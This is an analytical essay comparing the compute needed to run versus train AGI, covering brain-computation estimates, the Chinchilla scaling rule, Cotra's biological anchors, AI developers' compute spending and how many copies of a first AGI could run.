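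| Running compute (FLOP/s) | Training, unadjusted lifetime anchor (FLOP) | Training, Chinchilla rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | 3×10²⁵ |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 10²³ | 3×10²⁷ |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's best guess) | 10²⁴ | 3×10²⁹ |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10²⁶ | 3×10³³ |

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000. Under the Chinchilla rule, this uncertainty becomes a factor of 100 million in the compute needed for training. This is the best argument that such estimates are more informative about creating AGI than about running it.

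Byrnes argued instead that the brain's slow chemistry would make an AGI harder to design. The squared relationship depends on the total computing rate, and slow processes add little to that. If modelling gene expression in every neuron raised *R* by half, training compute would rise by a factor of 2.25. This is a larger effect than on running compute, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties.

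The exact power depends on how fast the need for data grows with model size. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) used older scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's errors from its size and training data. Under these laws, training compute grows with the number of parameters raised to a power between 1.5 and 2, so a model ten times larger needs between 32 and 100 times as much training compute. Cotra uses a power of 1.8. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times as much training compute under the Chinchilla rule as under Cotra's assumption.

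### How far have developers moved away from the rule?

The Chinchilla experiments showed that training compute doesn't determine running compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, four times as many as Chinchilla, and used the same amount of training compute. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and took a quarter as much compute to run.

As nostalgebraist pointed out, Chinchilla has an odd effect on Cotra's forecast. It showed how to train capable models with less compute, which should bring AGI closer. But the neural-network anchors assume that a transformative model will use about as much compute to run as a brain. With the model's size fixed, a rule that calls for more data per parameter raises the estimate of training compute and pushes the forecast date back. Under Cotra's method, nostalgebraist wrote, AGI always has to wait for a "sufficiently expensive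 model", however good the cheaper ones become.

Developers also often train small models for much longer than the rule recommends. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's size to the aperture of a telescope and the length of training to the exposure time. A small telescope can still take a sharp picture if it collects light for long enough. A company that expects millions of customers has good reason to train a small model for longer, since a smaller model saves compute every time somebody uses it.

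Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and training takes 7×10²³ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same training compute would go to a model with 77 billion parameters, which would take almost ten times as much compute to run. The larger model should be more capable, so the developer gives up some capability to reduce running compute. Someone who knew only the small model's running compute and applied the Chinchilla rule would underestimate its training compute by a factor of almost 100.

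Large models have the opposite problem, because the rule can require more text than developers have. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum essay from June 2026, puts the largest training set among leading open models at 40 trillion tokens. That is enough for 2 trillion parameters under the Chinchilla rule. A model that runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have 50 trillion parameters and need 10¹⁵ tokens, 25 times the size of that training set. Training it on only 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2×10²⁸ FLOP instead of 3×10²⁹, but the model would be worse than one with enough data. As long as the amount of text stays fixed, training compute grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, so its relationship to running compute is linear again.

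Mixture-of-experts models loosen the rule in another way. They contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token takes about as much arithmetic to run as an ordinary model with 100 billion, although it still needs memory for all trillion. If the amount of data it needs depends on its total size, training it takes about ten times as much compute as training the ordinary model. But training compute still grows with the square of the compute per token as long as developers keep using a tenth of the parameters, because doubling the model's size doubles both the compute per token and the number of training tokens.

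Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and learns from a score, is harder to fit into the formula. It became a central part of training leading models in 2025, mostly on problems in mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answer. A model learning from text has something to predict at every token, but a model learning from a score may write 10,000 tokens and find out only whether the final answer was right. Writing them takes 2*N* FLOP per token and learning from them takes another 6*N*, so a billion such attempts by a model with 500 billion parameters would use 4×10²⁵ FLOP.

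For a fixed number of attempts, training compute grows in proportion to *N*. But the Chinchilla experiments don't show how many attempts a larger model needs, and each attempt takes more compute as the task gets longer. Task length plays the same role as Cotra's horizon length. A model scored only after a day's work will learn far more slowly per FLOP than one scored every minute.

Reinforcement learning also trains models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Two models with the same number of parameters can use very different amounts of compute on the same task, so we can no longer infer from a model's size how much compute it needs to run at human speed.

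The rule 0.3 × *R*² is reasonable for one way of training language models, but it isn't a general law about intelligence. Training compute can grow linearly or quadratically with the compute needed to run the system, depending on what the developer is short of. Either way, a higher estimate for running the system means a higher estimate for training it, if everything else stays the same.

### How many years of running does training pay for?

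The ratio of training compute to running compute shows how long one copy could run on the compute used to create it. Suppose a model has *N* parameters, trains on *D* tokens, and then runs at *r* tokens per second:

6*N* × *D* ÷ (2*N* × *r*) = 3*D* / *r* seconds

The number of parameters cancels out. A larger model has a higher ratio only because it trains on more data.

A model with 5×10¹¹ parameters that follows the Chinchilla rule trains on 10¹³ tokens, which takes 3×10²⁵ FLOP. Running it takes 10¹² FLOP per token, so the same compute could produce 3×10¹³ tokens. One instance producing 10 tokens per second would need 3×10¹² seconds, or about 95,000 years, to produce that many. The same calculation gives about 2,900 years for GPT-3 and 380,000 years for a model trained on 40 trillion tokens.

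These figures depend heavily on the assumed speed of 10 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but a model that reasons at length may need many more tokens to keep up with a person. At 1,000 tokens per second, the 95,000 instance-years fall to 950.

Byrnes gave a figure of 20 instance-years for a human engineer and quoted Karnofsky's figure of "several hundred million" for AI. Karnofsky's figure describes a much larger training run than any in the examples above. At 10 tokens per second, a ratio of 300 million would require about 3×10¹⁶ tokens, 800 times as many as the largest open training set. Karnofsky's figure is roughly what Cotra's method would predict for a brain-sized model that learns from tasks a few minutes long. Her short-horizon median works out at about 30 million instance-years, and her medium-horizon median at almost 100 billion.

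The ten-million-fold gap between the two figures is therefore the product of two factors. There is a factor of about 5,000 between a person and the model with 5×10¹¹ parameters, and another of about 3,000 between that model and Karnofsky's hypothetical AGI. Only the first compares people with a training recipe that developers have used. The second comes from assuming that an AGI will be far larger than that model and need correspondingly more data. If an AGI is the size of current models, or learns more efficiently, the gap would be much smaller.

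### Why does a human upbringing take so little computation?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes mostly avoids generalizing, because algorithms differ. If the brain's learning algorithm learns more from each experience than current methods do, an AGI that used it would also have a low ratio of training compute to running compute. Byrnes concludes that people could then train an AGI from scratch on ordinary gaming hardware.

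Byrnes summarises a different explanation from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which human brains are undertrained for their size. Under the Chinchilla rule, a brain would learn best with a childhood of millions of years, but our ancestors would have died of other causes long before it ended. A quick calculation supports the figure. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as one parameter, the rule calls for 2×10¹⁵ tokens, which would take over 6 million years at 10 tokens per second.

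Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's memory capacity is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests, that people's skills seem to level off with practice in a way that doesn't fit the theory well, and that the cortex learns too differently from a language model for the Chinchilla rule to apply. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because even if the brain had only 100 GB of capacity and each byte counted as a parameter, the ideal childhood would still last about 6,000 years. His later correction about storage capacity weakens it further.

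A bigger problem is that size can make up for only so much missing data. In the older scaling law that *Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses, a model's error depends on the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the model grows, and the other shrinks as the training data grows, so even an infinitely large model would still have the error from limited data. Twenty years of human experience at 10 tokens per second comes to about 6 billion tokens, a fiftieth of what GPT-3 trained on. If people learned by the same law from the same kind of data, no brain could be large enough to make up the difference. Shulman's explanation therefore also requires people to have better data, a better starting point or a better algorithm.

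*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that many comparisons of how much data people and neural networks need to learn are unfair, because they compare a person with years of experience to a network that starts from nothing. It describes an experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the changed game, compared with under two minutes for the original. Children also learn from much more than words. By the essay's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a large 2026 text collection contains.

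Byrnes replied in the comments that people who are born blind, or are both deaf and blind, are just as intelligent as everyone else. This is strong evidence against the idea that people learn quickly mainly because they see so much.

The essay also describes AI systems that learn quickly by practising on their own predictions. EfficientZero V2, for example, learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses these predictions to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its average score on a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, although it did very badly at some games that require long exploration. According to the essay, developers can make AI learn from less data, but usually by using more compute on each piece of data, and training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best gaming card could supply.

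Imagination, replay and planning may explain why people need so little data, but they can't explain why people need so little computation, because the brain does them within its ordinary computing rate. The 20 instance-years already include that computation. If imagination takes more computation than Carlsmith or Byrnes allowed for, the brain's running compute is higher than they thought, but the ratio is still 20. Byrnes also noted that a person who is replaying a memory usually isn't paying attention to anything else, so replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

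The 20 instance-years don't include the work evolution did before a person was born. Evolution supplied the learning algorithm, the drives that direct it, and perhaps some knowledge of the world. An AI developer needs a source for these too. If researchers can work them out and write them down, the developer pays for research instead of training compute. If not, the developer has to find them through training, which could take any amount of compute up to Cotra's evolution anchor.

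The low human ratio therefore shows that a system with the right starting point can learn skilled work in about 20 instance-years of computation, but nobody knows how to write that starting point. Byrnes notes that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. The essay's author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few familiar additions, could learn from about two years of varied driving experience to drive as well as a person. That version would need over 1,000 times as much memory as the computer in a current Tesla. We would learn more about the compute needed to train an AGI from an experiment like that than from a better count of synapses.

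Even if Byrnes is right, a gaming card couldn't train an adult AGI quickly. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 instance-years is about 6×10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 4090 more than 20 years at its full theoretical speed. A thousand cards could do the same computation in a little over a week, but only if the system could have many experiences at once and combine what it learned from them.

### Can the brain tell us what a different design would cost?

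In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that brains and computers use resources so differently that you can infer almost nothing about one's needs from the other's consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He made the same objection to Cotra's anchors. Evolution arrived at the human brain by a different path from the one a company would take to AGI, and he saw no reason why the two should require similar amounts of compute. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculations irrelevant, and thought her dates for AGI were too late.

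Karnofsky responds in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra explicitly doesn't make. She asks when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model with the methods of 2020. She doesn't claim they will build it that way, and they may well find a cheaper way first. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the weaknesses he has heard people point out but still finds the method useful, because a rough limit can be informative even if the best estimate lies well inside it.

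This argument is a good defence of the running estimate as an upper limit on the compute an AGI needs in principle. The training estimates aren't guaranteed to be upper limits. Nobody has trained a brain-sized network by Cotra's formula and found that it works, so the neural-network anchors are upper limits only if her assumptions about data and horizon length hold. A human lifetime of learning is known to be enough to produce general intelligence, but only in a brain that develops from a human genome.

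Evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence without a designer, and the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for it covers only the animals' nervous systems. A developer repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment. For a worm with a 10,000-FLOP/s brain, that would probably take far more computation than simulating the worm. Cotra thought natural selection was so wasteful that a developer could improve on it greatly, and she gave a 90% chance that 2020 methods would need no more computation than her evolution anchor.

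Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against the training estimates than against the running estimates. It would be stronger still if researchers had since abandoned neural networks for something that made Cotra's calculations meaningless. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this had not happened by 2026, and developers were still making progress with more compute and steadily better algorithms. Training compute is therefore useful to measure, but we still don't know from this how much an AGI needs.

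## Which cost decides when AGI arrives?

The first forecasts of this kind dated AGI by the cost of running it. Human-level AI, they assumed, would follow soon after a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, find versions of this argument in the work of Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge:

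1. Computers keep improving exponentially, so within several decades a machine more powerful than the brain will be inexpensive.
2. Once such machines are inexpensive, somebody will probably develop software with human-level abilities within two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060.

Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) describes a slower version in which, for example, brain-scale processors are cheap by 2040 and human-level AI follows within 30 years. Moravec was more optimistic. In 1997 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in the 2020s. In 2009 he thought this would take another 20 or 30 years, but he still expected robots to surpass people well before 2050.

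The second step is the weak one. Cheap hardware lets more people try ideas and make up for some bad ones with brute force, but the argument includes no reason why this should take two decades rather than two years or two centuries.

### What running a brain cost in 2015

Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, checked how close the hardware already was. Moravec had estimated that emulating a brain takes 10¹⁴ computer instructions per second, which she converted to about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2015 it cost about $10⁻¹³ to use one FLOP/s of computing power for an hour:

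3×10¹³ FLOP/s × $10⁻¹³ = $3 per hour

By the same calculation, in about 2009 the hardware became cheaper than a person who earns $100 an hour. If Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, AI should already have been replacing people in 2015.

Moravec didn't expect AGI until the hardware's price fell to $1,000, because he thought nobody would waste a machine worth tens of millions of dollars on work that any person can do. Grace found this hard to understand. A $1,000 brain that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs 16 cents an hour, and it could earn several hundred times as much. She thought somebody would build an AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, which puts the date a bit over a decade earlier.

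She repeated the calculation for other estimates, assuming that computing would keep getting ten times cheaper every four years. The last column of the table adds a 2026 price, based on an H100 that rents for $2 an hour and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in its fast mode.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 per hour (Grace) | Cost per hour in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
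| Moravec | 3×10¹³ | $3 | 2009 | 6 cents |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 | $20 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 | $2,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical compartments | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 | $20 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 | $20 billion |

The 2026 prices are about ten times higher than Grace's trend would give, though rental prices also cover electricity and the owner's profit. The 2026 prices are also calculated for a program that can use the chip's full speed, and Cannell doubts that anything wired like a brain can.

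Even if Moravec's estimate was too low, Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have cost $100 an hour in 2015, which was already competitive with a well-paid professional. Running costs are the main obstacle today only under the estimates for detailed emulations, and an AGI doesn't need to be a detailed emulation. Grace pointed out that if hardware passed brain scale and nothing notable happened, that would rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important, and might be a reason to expect AGI later.

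The version with a delay has held up better. Adding two decades to Grace's dates for Moravec and Kurzweil gives 2029 and 2039, and many current forecasts fall in that range. The match may be partly luck, since nobody had a good reason for choosing two decades. But training an AGI takes far more computation than running it, so it makes sense that AGI would arrive some time after the hardware to run it became affordable.

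### Forecasts based on training compute

Cotra's anchors are estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model. To turn them into a date, she had to predict when a developer could afford that much compute, which depends on how much developers will spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

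In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's median date was 2050. Reviewing her forecast for Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing, and right that progress would come from building much larger data centres. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over six years, the rate she expected would reduce the compute needed for a given result about fivefold, and the actual rate about 700-fold. Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that most forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

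Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was off by a factor of about 150. Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s would have had a similar effect, but this error had nothing to do with the brain. Cotra underestimated how much research would improve algorithms.

*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported that Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by August 2022. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons for the change were that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI, that training on short tasks might be enough, and that progress had been surprisingly fast. None of these is a new estimate of the brain's computing rate either.

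A forecast like this depends heavily on the judgement of whoever chooses the inputs. One forecaster who put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet got a median of about 2030. The method is therefore more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the date.

Some forecasters now predict narrower milestones that they can compare with current systems. Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI could reach it without being an AGI, since plenty of intellectual work isn't programming.

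### A human lifetime for $200,000

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out how cheap the lifetime anchor had become. He estimated that the computation in a human lifetime was roughly 3×10²³ FLOP, about a third of Cotra's unadjusted figure, and that it cost about $200,000, which he expected to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At Grace's 2015 prices, the same computation would have cost about $8 million, so a well-funded laboratory might have tried it once or twice. Such a laboratory can now try it many times and follow up the best results with much larger training runs.

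Greenblatt's argument improves on Moravec's because it is based on the compute needed for learning instead of the compute needed for thinking. If an algorithm exists that learns as efficiently as a person, many research groups can now afford to test it at full scale.

Researchers still have to think of the algorithm first, and how much cheap compute helps depends on what experiments reveal. Suppose an algorithm involves 20 design choices with two options each, and each good choice makes the system learn a little better. Researchers could test the choices one at a time, and 20 runs at $200,000 each would cost $4 million. But if the system learns nothing until all 20 choices are right, there are about a million combinations to test, which would cost about $200 billion. Real research is probably somewhere in between, and researchers can run most of their tests at a much smaller scale. But some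 missing ideas may not be on anyone's list of options, and running more experiments from the list won't find them. Jonas and Kording ran into a similar problem with their simulated microprocessor.

Greenblatt was replying to someone who had argued that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. This person saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years if language models stopped improving. The argument is reasonable, but until recently almost nobody could afford to test a candidate algorithm at full scale, so most of the field's long record of failure comes from before this kind of search was possible.

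Asked why a lifetime should be the right comparison when evolution used so much more computation, Greenblatt said he gave evolution some weight, but less than a lifetime, because evolution seems so inefficient. He put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if current progress stalls. That is high enough to matter, but it is not a prediction that experiments using little compute will find the algorithm soon.

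### Where developers' compute goes

OpenAI's spending shows what creating a leading AI system costs in practice. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and about $2 billion on compute for serving users. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to the final training runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research, and models that OpenAI never released.

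*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they went public. The table combines these results with Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending and figures for Anthropic from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware).

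| Company and period | Compute for R&D | Compute for serving users | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | not known |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including its own use of Claude | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | not known |
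| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

(Denain and Wu's percentages for MiniMax and Z.ai cover a full year each, so the periods don't match exactly.)

Research compute is therefore the larger cost of creation, at least where it can be separated from the final training runs. At OpenAI, everything other than the final runs cost about nine times as much as those runs. Denain and Wu warn that this compares spending, and that experiments use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs and waiting time. But the other work would have to get about one-ninth as many FLOP per dollar for the two to use the same number of FLOP. A bigger problem is that some of this work, such as generating training data, is arguably part of training.

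The final run may also be getting less important. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how developers have since come to rely on other methods, such as training one model on another's output. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. But GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending had grown from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year.

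OpenAI's audited accounts broadly agree with these estimates. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports $7.81 billion for research and development in 2024, a figure that should also include salaries, and $2.65 billion for the cost of revenue, which is mostly spending on serving customers. These rose to $19.18 billion and $7.5 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI, received $10.59 billion of the research spending.

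Anthropic says in its filing that its customers want more compute than it has, yet it used at least 66% of its compute in the first half of 2026 for training, research and its own work. Since it turns away paying customers to run more experiments, it presumably thinks that creating the next system is the harder problem.

Followers may need less research. They can read what the leaders publish, train on the leaders' output, or learn from the leaders that something is possible. MiniMax, which had the highest share for final runs, fits this pattern. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would be too without its video models. Three companies aren't enough to show how much less research followers need.

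The extra compute for research has a fairly small effect on a forecast like Cotra's. If a developer needs ten times as much compute as the final run, the estimates rise by a factor of ten, but they already range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If spending quadruples each year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

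The compute needed for research also depends on the compute needed to run the model. An experiment usually involves training or running some version of the model, so if a model takes ten times as much compute per token, every experiment with the same number of tokens takes ten times as much compute too. If a high estimate of the brain's FLOP/s were right, a developer who wanted to build something brain-sized would therefore be delayed by both the final run and all the experiments before it. But developers of language models can measure how much compute their own models need, and they learn little from the brain about how much the next experiment will take.

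### Does AGI need a new method?

The strongest AI systems of 2026 came from large-scale training rather than from reverse engineering the brain. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the two highest overall scores in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and both came from the approach that began with language models. An Anthropic researcher who had studied linguistics and neuroscience told Air Street Press, in *Turning compute into intelligence*, that he had brought the scientific method from those fields, not ideas for brain-inspired designs.

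In 2025 Byrnes argued that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them up to existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way to go far beyond it. People did go far beyond what they knew, inventing farming, science and computers with essentially the same brain design, which evolved before any of these existed. He thinks the main reason is the cortex's learning algorithm, and that researchers will discover it by experimenting with small models.

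One of Byrnes's examples is running a restaurant. He expects developers to prepare a language model for this by collecting thousands of restaurant owners' emails, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A person who opens a restaurant does neither, and learns on the job. Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI, which includes founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

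His critics doubt that the cortex has such a secret. The neuroscientist Beren Millidge has written that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another critic, who used to model a deeper part of the brain, thinks language models do roughly what the cortex does but lack counterparts to the deeper parts. If so, developers could add the missing parts to a language model instead of starting again. Others argue that scale matters more than design, because several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better. This argument is weak because all these designs learn from the same kind of data in much the same way, so they may share a limit that a different approach would avoid.

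We have better evidence on whether imitation sets a ceiling. In 2025 one participant in the debate complained that more than 95% of the non-trivial proofs he requested from OpenAI's o3 model were wrong. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. A new result can't be copied from existing text, so in mathematics at least, trained models have passed the ceiling Byrnes described, partly through reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct proof even if no person has written it.

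This doesn't show that the same methods will work everywhere. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but it takes years to find out whether someone has run a company well. The disagreement is now mostly about work like running a company, where feedback is slow and the worker has to keep learning. Developers might get AI to do such work with more training and better memory, or they might need something closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

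If Byrnes is right, the date of AGI depends on when somebody has the right idea, and estimates of running or training compute are little help in predicting it. His critics' view implies that the date depends on how much developers can spend on experiments and training, and how quickly they improve their methods. A third possibility is that language models fall short of AGI but become good enough at research to find the missing method themselves, in which case the date would depend partly on how many of them developers can afford to run.

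### When running costs affect the date

A model that usually fails at a task may succeed if it can try often enough. Suppose it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a computer can recognise a correct answer. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If a model needs up to 300 attempts to find an answer, the answer costs up to $300 at $1 per attempt and up to $300,000 at $1,000 per attempt. At the higher price, most users would wait for a better model that can solve the problem in a few tries. So when models are cheap to run, weaker ones reach some results sooner. Repeated attempts work best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. They don't help if the model has no chance of finding the answer, and they help less if it makes the same mistake every time.

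The date of the first AGI also depends on whether the definition limits running costs. A system might do any skilled person's job but use so much computation that an hour of work costs $10,000. It would be an AGI by the definition used here, but too expensive to compete with people by Grace's standard of $100 an hour, so a forecaster who used her standard would give a later date.

Using AI to do AI research may have the largest effect on timelines. Soni reports in Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, although it didn't work fully autonomously on any of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. At OpenAI, researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. So the cost of running one system has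 become part of the cost of creating the next. Tom Davidson added this kind of feedback to Cotra's model in 2023.

How much the agents bring the date forward depends on what is holding research back. If research is short of people to write code and analyse results, 30,000 agents should help a great deal. If it is short of chips for experiments, they help less, and they also use chips themselves. Few chips are spare. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of tokens is growing three to four times a year, while demand is growing about ten times.

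An illustrative calculation shows how much the running cost matters here. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents kept one H100 busy at $2 an hour, they would cost about $530 million a year, less than 5% of the company's annual rate of spending on R&D compute in early 2026. If each agent needed ten chips, the cost would be $5.3 billion, almost half of that spending. If each needed a hundred, Anthropic couldn't run them all even if it gave up every experiment and training run.

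## Which cost decides how fast the world changes after the first AGI?

The developer of the first AGI may be able to run one copy of it or many millions. Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that the number depends on whether hardware or software was the last obstacle, and that the takeoff will be gradual if it was hardware and abrupt if it was software.

Suppose researchers know how to write an AGI program, but no computer is fast enough to run it. The first computer fast enough will probably be the most powerful one its owners can afford, so they will have little left over for a second copy. The number of AGIs will then grow only as fast as people can make more and better chips.

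If software is the last obstacle, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing idea. At the rate Grace assumed, computing becomes ten times cheaper every four years. If the search goes on for 12 years after the hardware is ready, a project that could have afforded one copy at the start can afford a thousand at the end. This surplus, called a compute overhang, leads to a large AGI population only if the hardware's owners switch their hardware to running AI, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* notes. Salamon (2011) points out that they could also use the extra hardware to run an AGI that thinks much faster than a person.

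*Why early singularities are softer* concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. It is hard to argue for a takeoff that is both late and gradual. Sandberg thought software might well be the real obstacle, because a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 had not produced a comparable increase in AI's intelligence. He also doubted that hiring more researchers would help much, since 10,000 probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten.

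The argument leaves out training. A developer may have enough hardware to run an AGI years before it has enough to train one. In that case hardware is the last obstacle, but takeoff can still be abrupt, because the developer can use the training chips to run copies of the system as soon as training ends. A shortage of hardware makes takeoff gradual only if each copy needs a large share of its developer's hardware.

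### What if the first AGI is an emulation?

A brain emulation needs a scan, a working model of each type of neuron, and enough computing power. If computing power is the last of these to become available, the first emulation will run on a huge computer, and others will follow as chips improve.

If scanning is the last technology to be ready, there may already be enough hardware to run many copies of the first person scanned. Each additional person would need a separate scan. A single current electron microscope would take about 190,000 years to scan one human brain, so the second person might be emulated long after the first.

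The change would be most abrupt if the neuron models came last. Laboratories might already have scans of several people, and whoever worked out the update rules could turn all the scans into running emulations at once, provided they had recorded the right molecules. Sandberg suggested working harder on emulation while hardware was still scarce, to make the takeoff more gradual, but he also saw that this could backfire if the neuroscience turned out to be the slow part.

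Even this overhang would be small today. AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock of AI chips would reach roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If a compressed emulation needs 20,000 H100s, the middle of the range, that stock could run about 2,000 emulations.

The emulations couldn't think very fast either. Each chip would handle about 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them once. It would have to do this for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, and no chip could start the next update until all of them had finished. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds per update, which isn't enough even without the time they need to exchange spikes. Five times human speed might be possible.

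### How many copies can the training hardware run?

For a trained system, we can calculate the number of copies from three quantities. If training takes *C* FLOP over *T* seconds, the developer's hardware must supply at least *C* / *T* FLOP/s. If each copy needs *R* FLOP/s, then:

copies = (*C* / *T*) ÷ *R* = (*C* / *R*) ÷ *T*

The number of copies is the training-to-running ratio (*C* / *R*, in instance-years) divided by the length of the training run in years.

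Tom Davidson used GPT-4 as an example. He assumed that training took 3×10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or 0.315 years, which means that the hardware supplied about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. (cash and Taylor's account of the calculation misprints the training compute as 2×10²⁵, which would give only 2×10¹⁸.) A copy that produces 10 tokens per second at 10¹² FLOP per token needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the hardware could run about 300,000 copies. The ratio gives the same answer, since the training compute would run one copy for about 95,000 years:

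95,000 ÷ 0.315 ≈ 300,000 copies

The next table applies the formula to other ratios. The 100-day training runs are an assumption, since few developers train a model for much longer than that.

| System | Training-to-running ratio (instance-years) | Length of training | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's human engineer | 20 | 100 days | about 70 |
| GPT-4, on Davidson's figures | 95,000 | 115 days | 300,000 |
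| Cotra's short-horizon median | 30 million | 100 days | about 110 million |
| Karnofsky's hypothetical AGI | 300 million | 100 days | about 1 billion |

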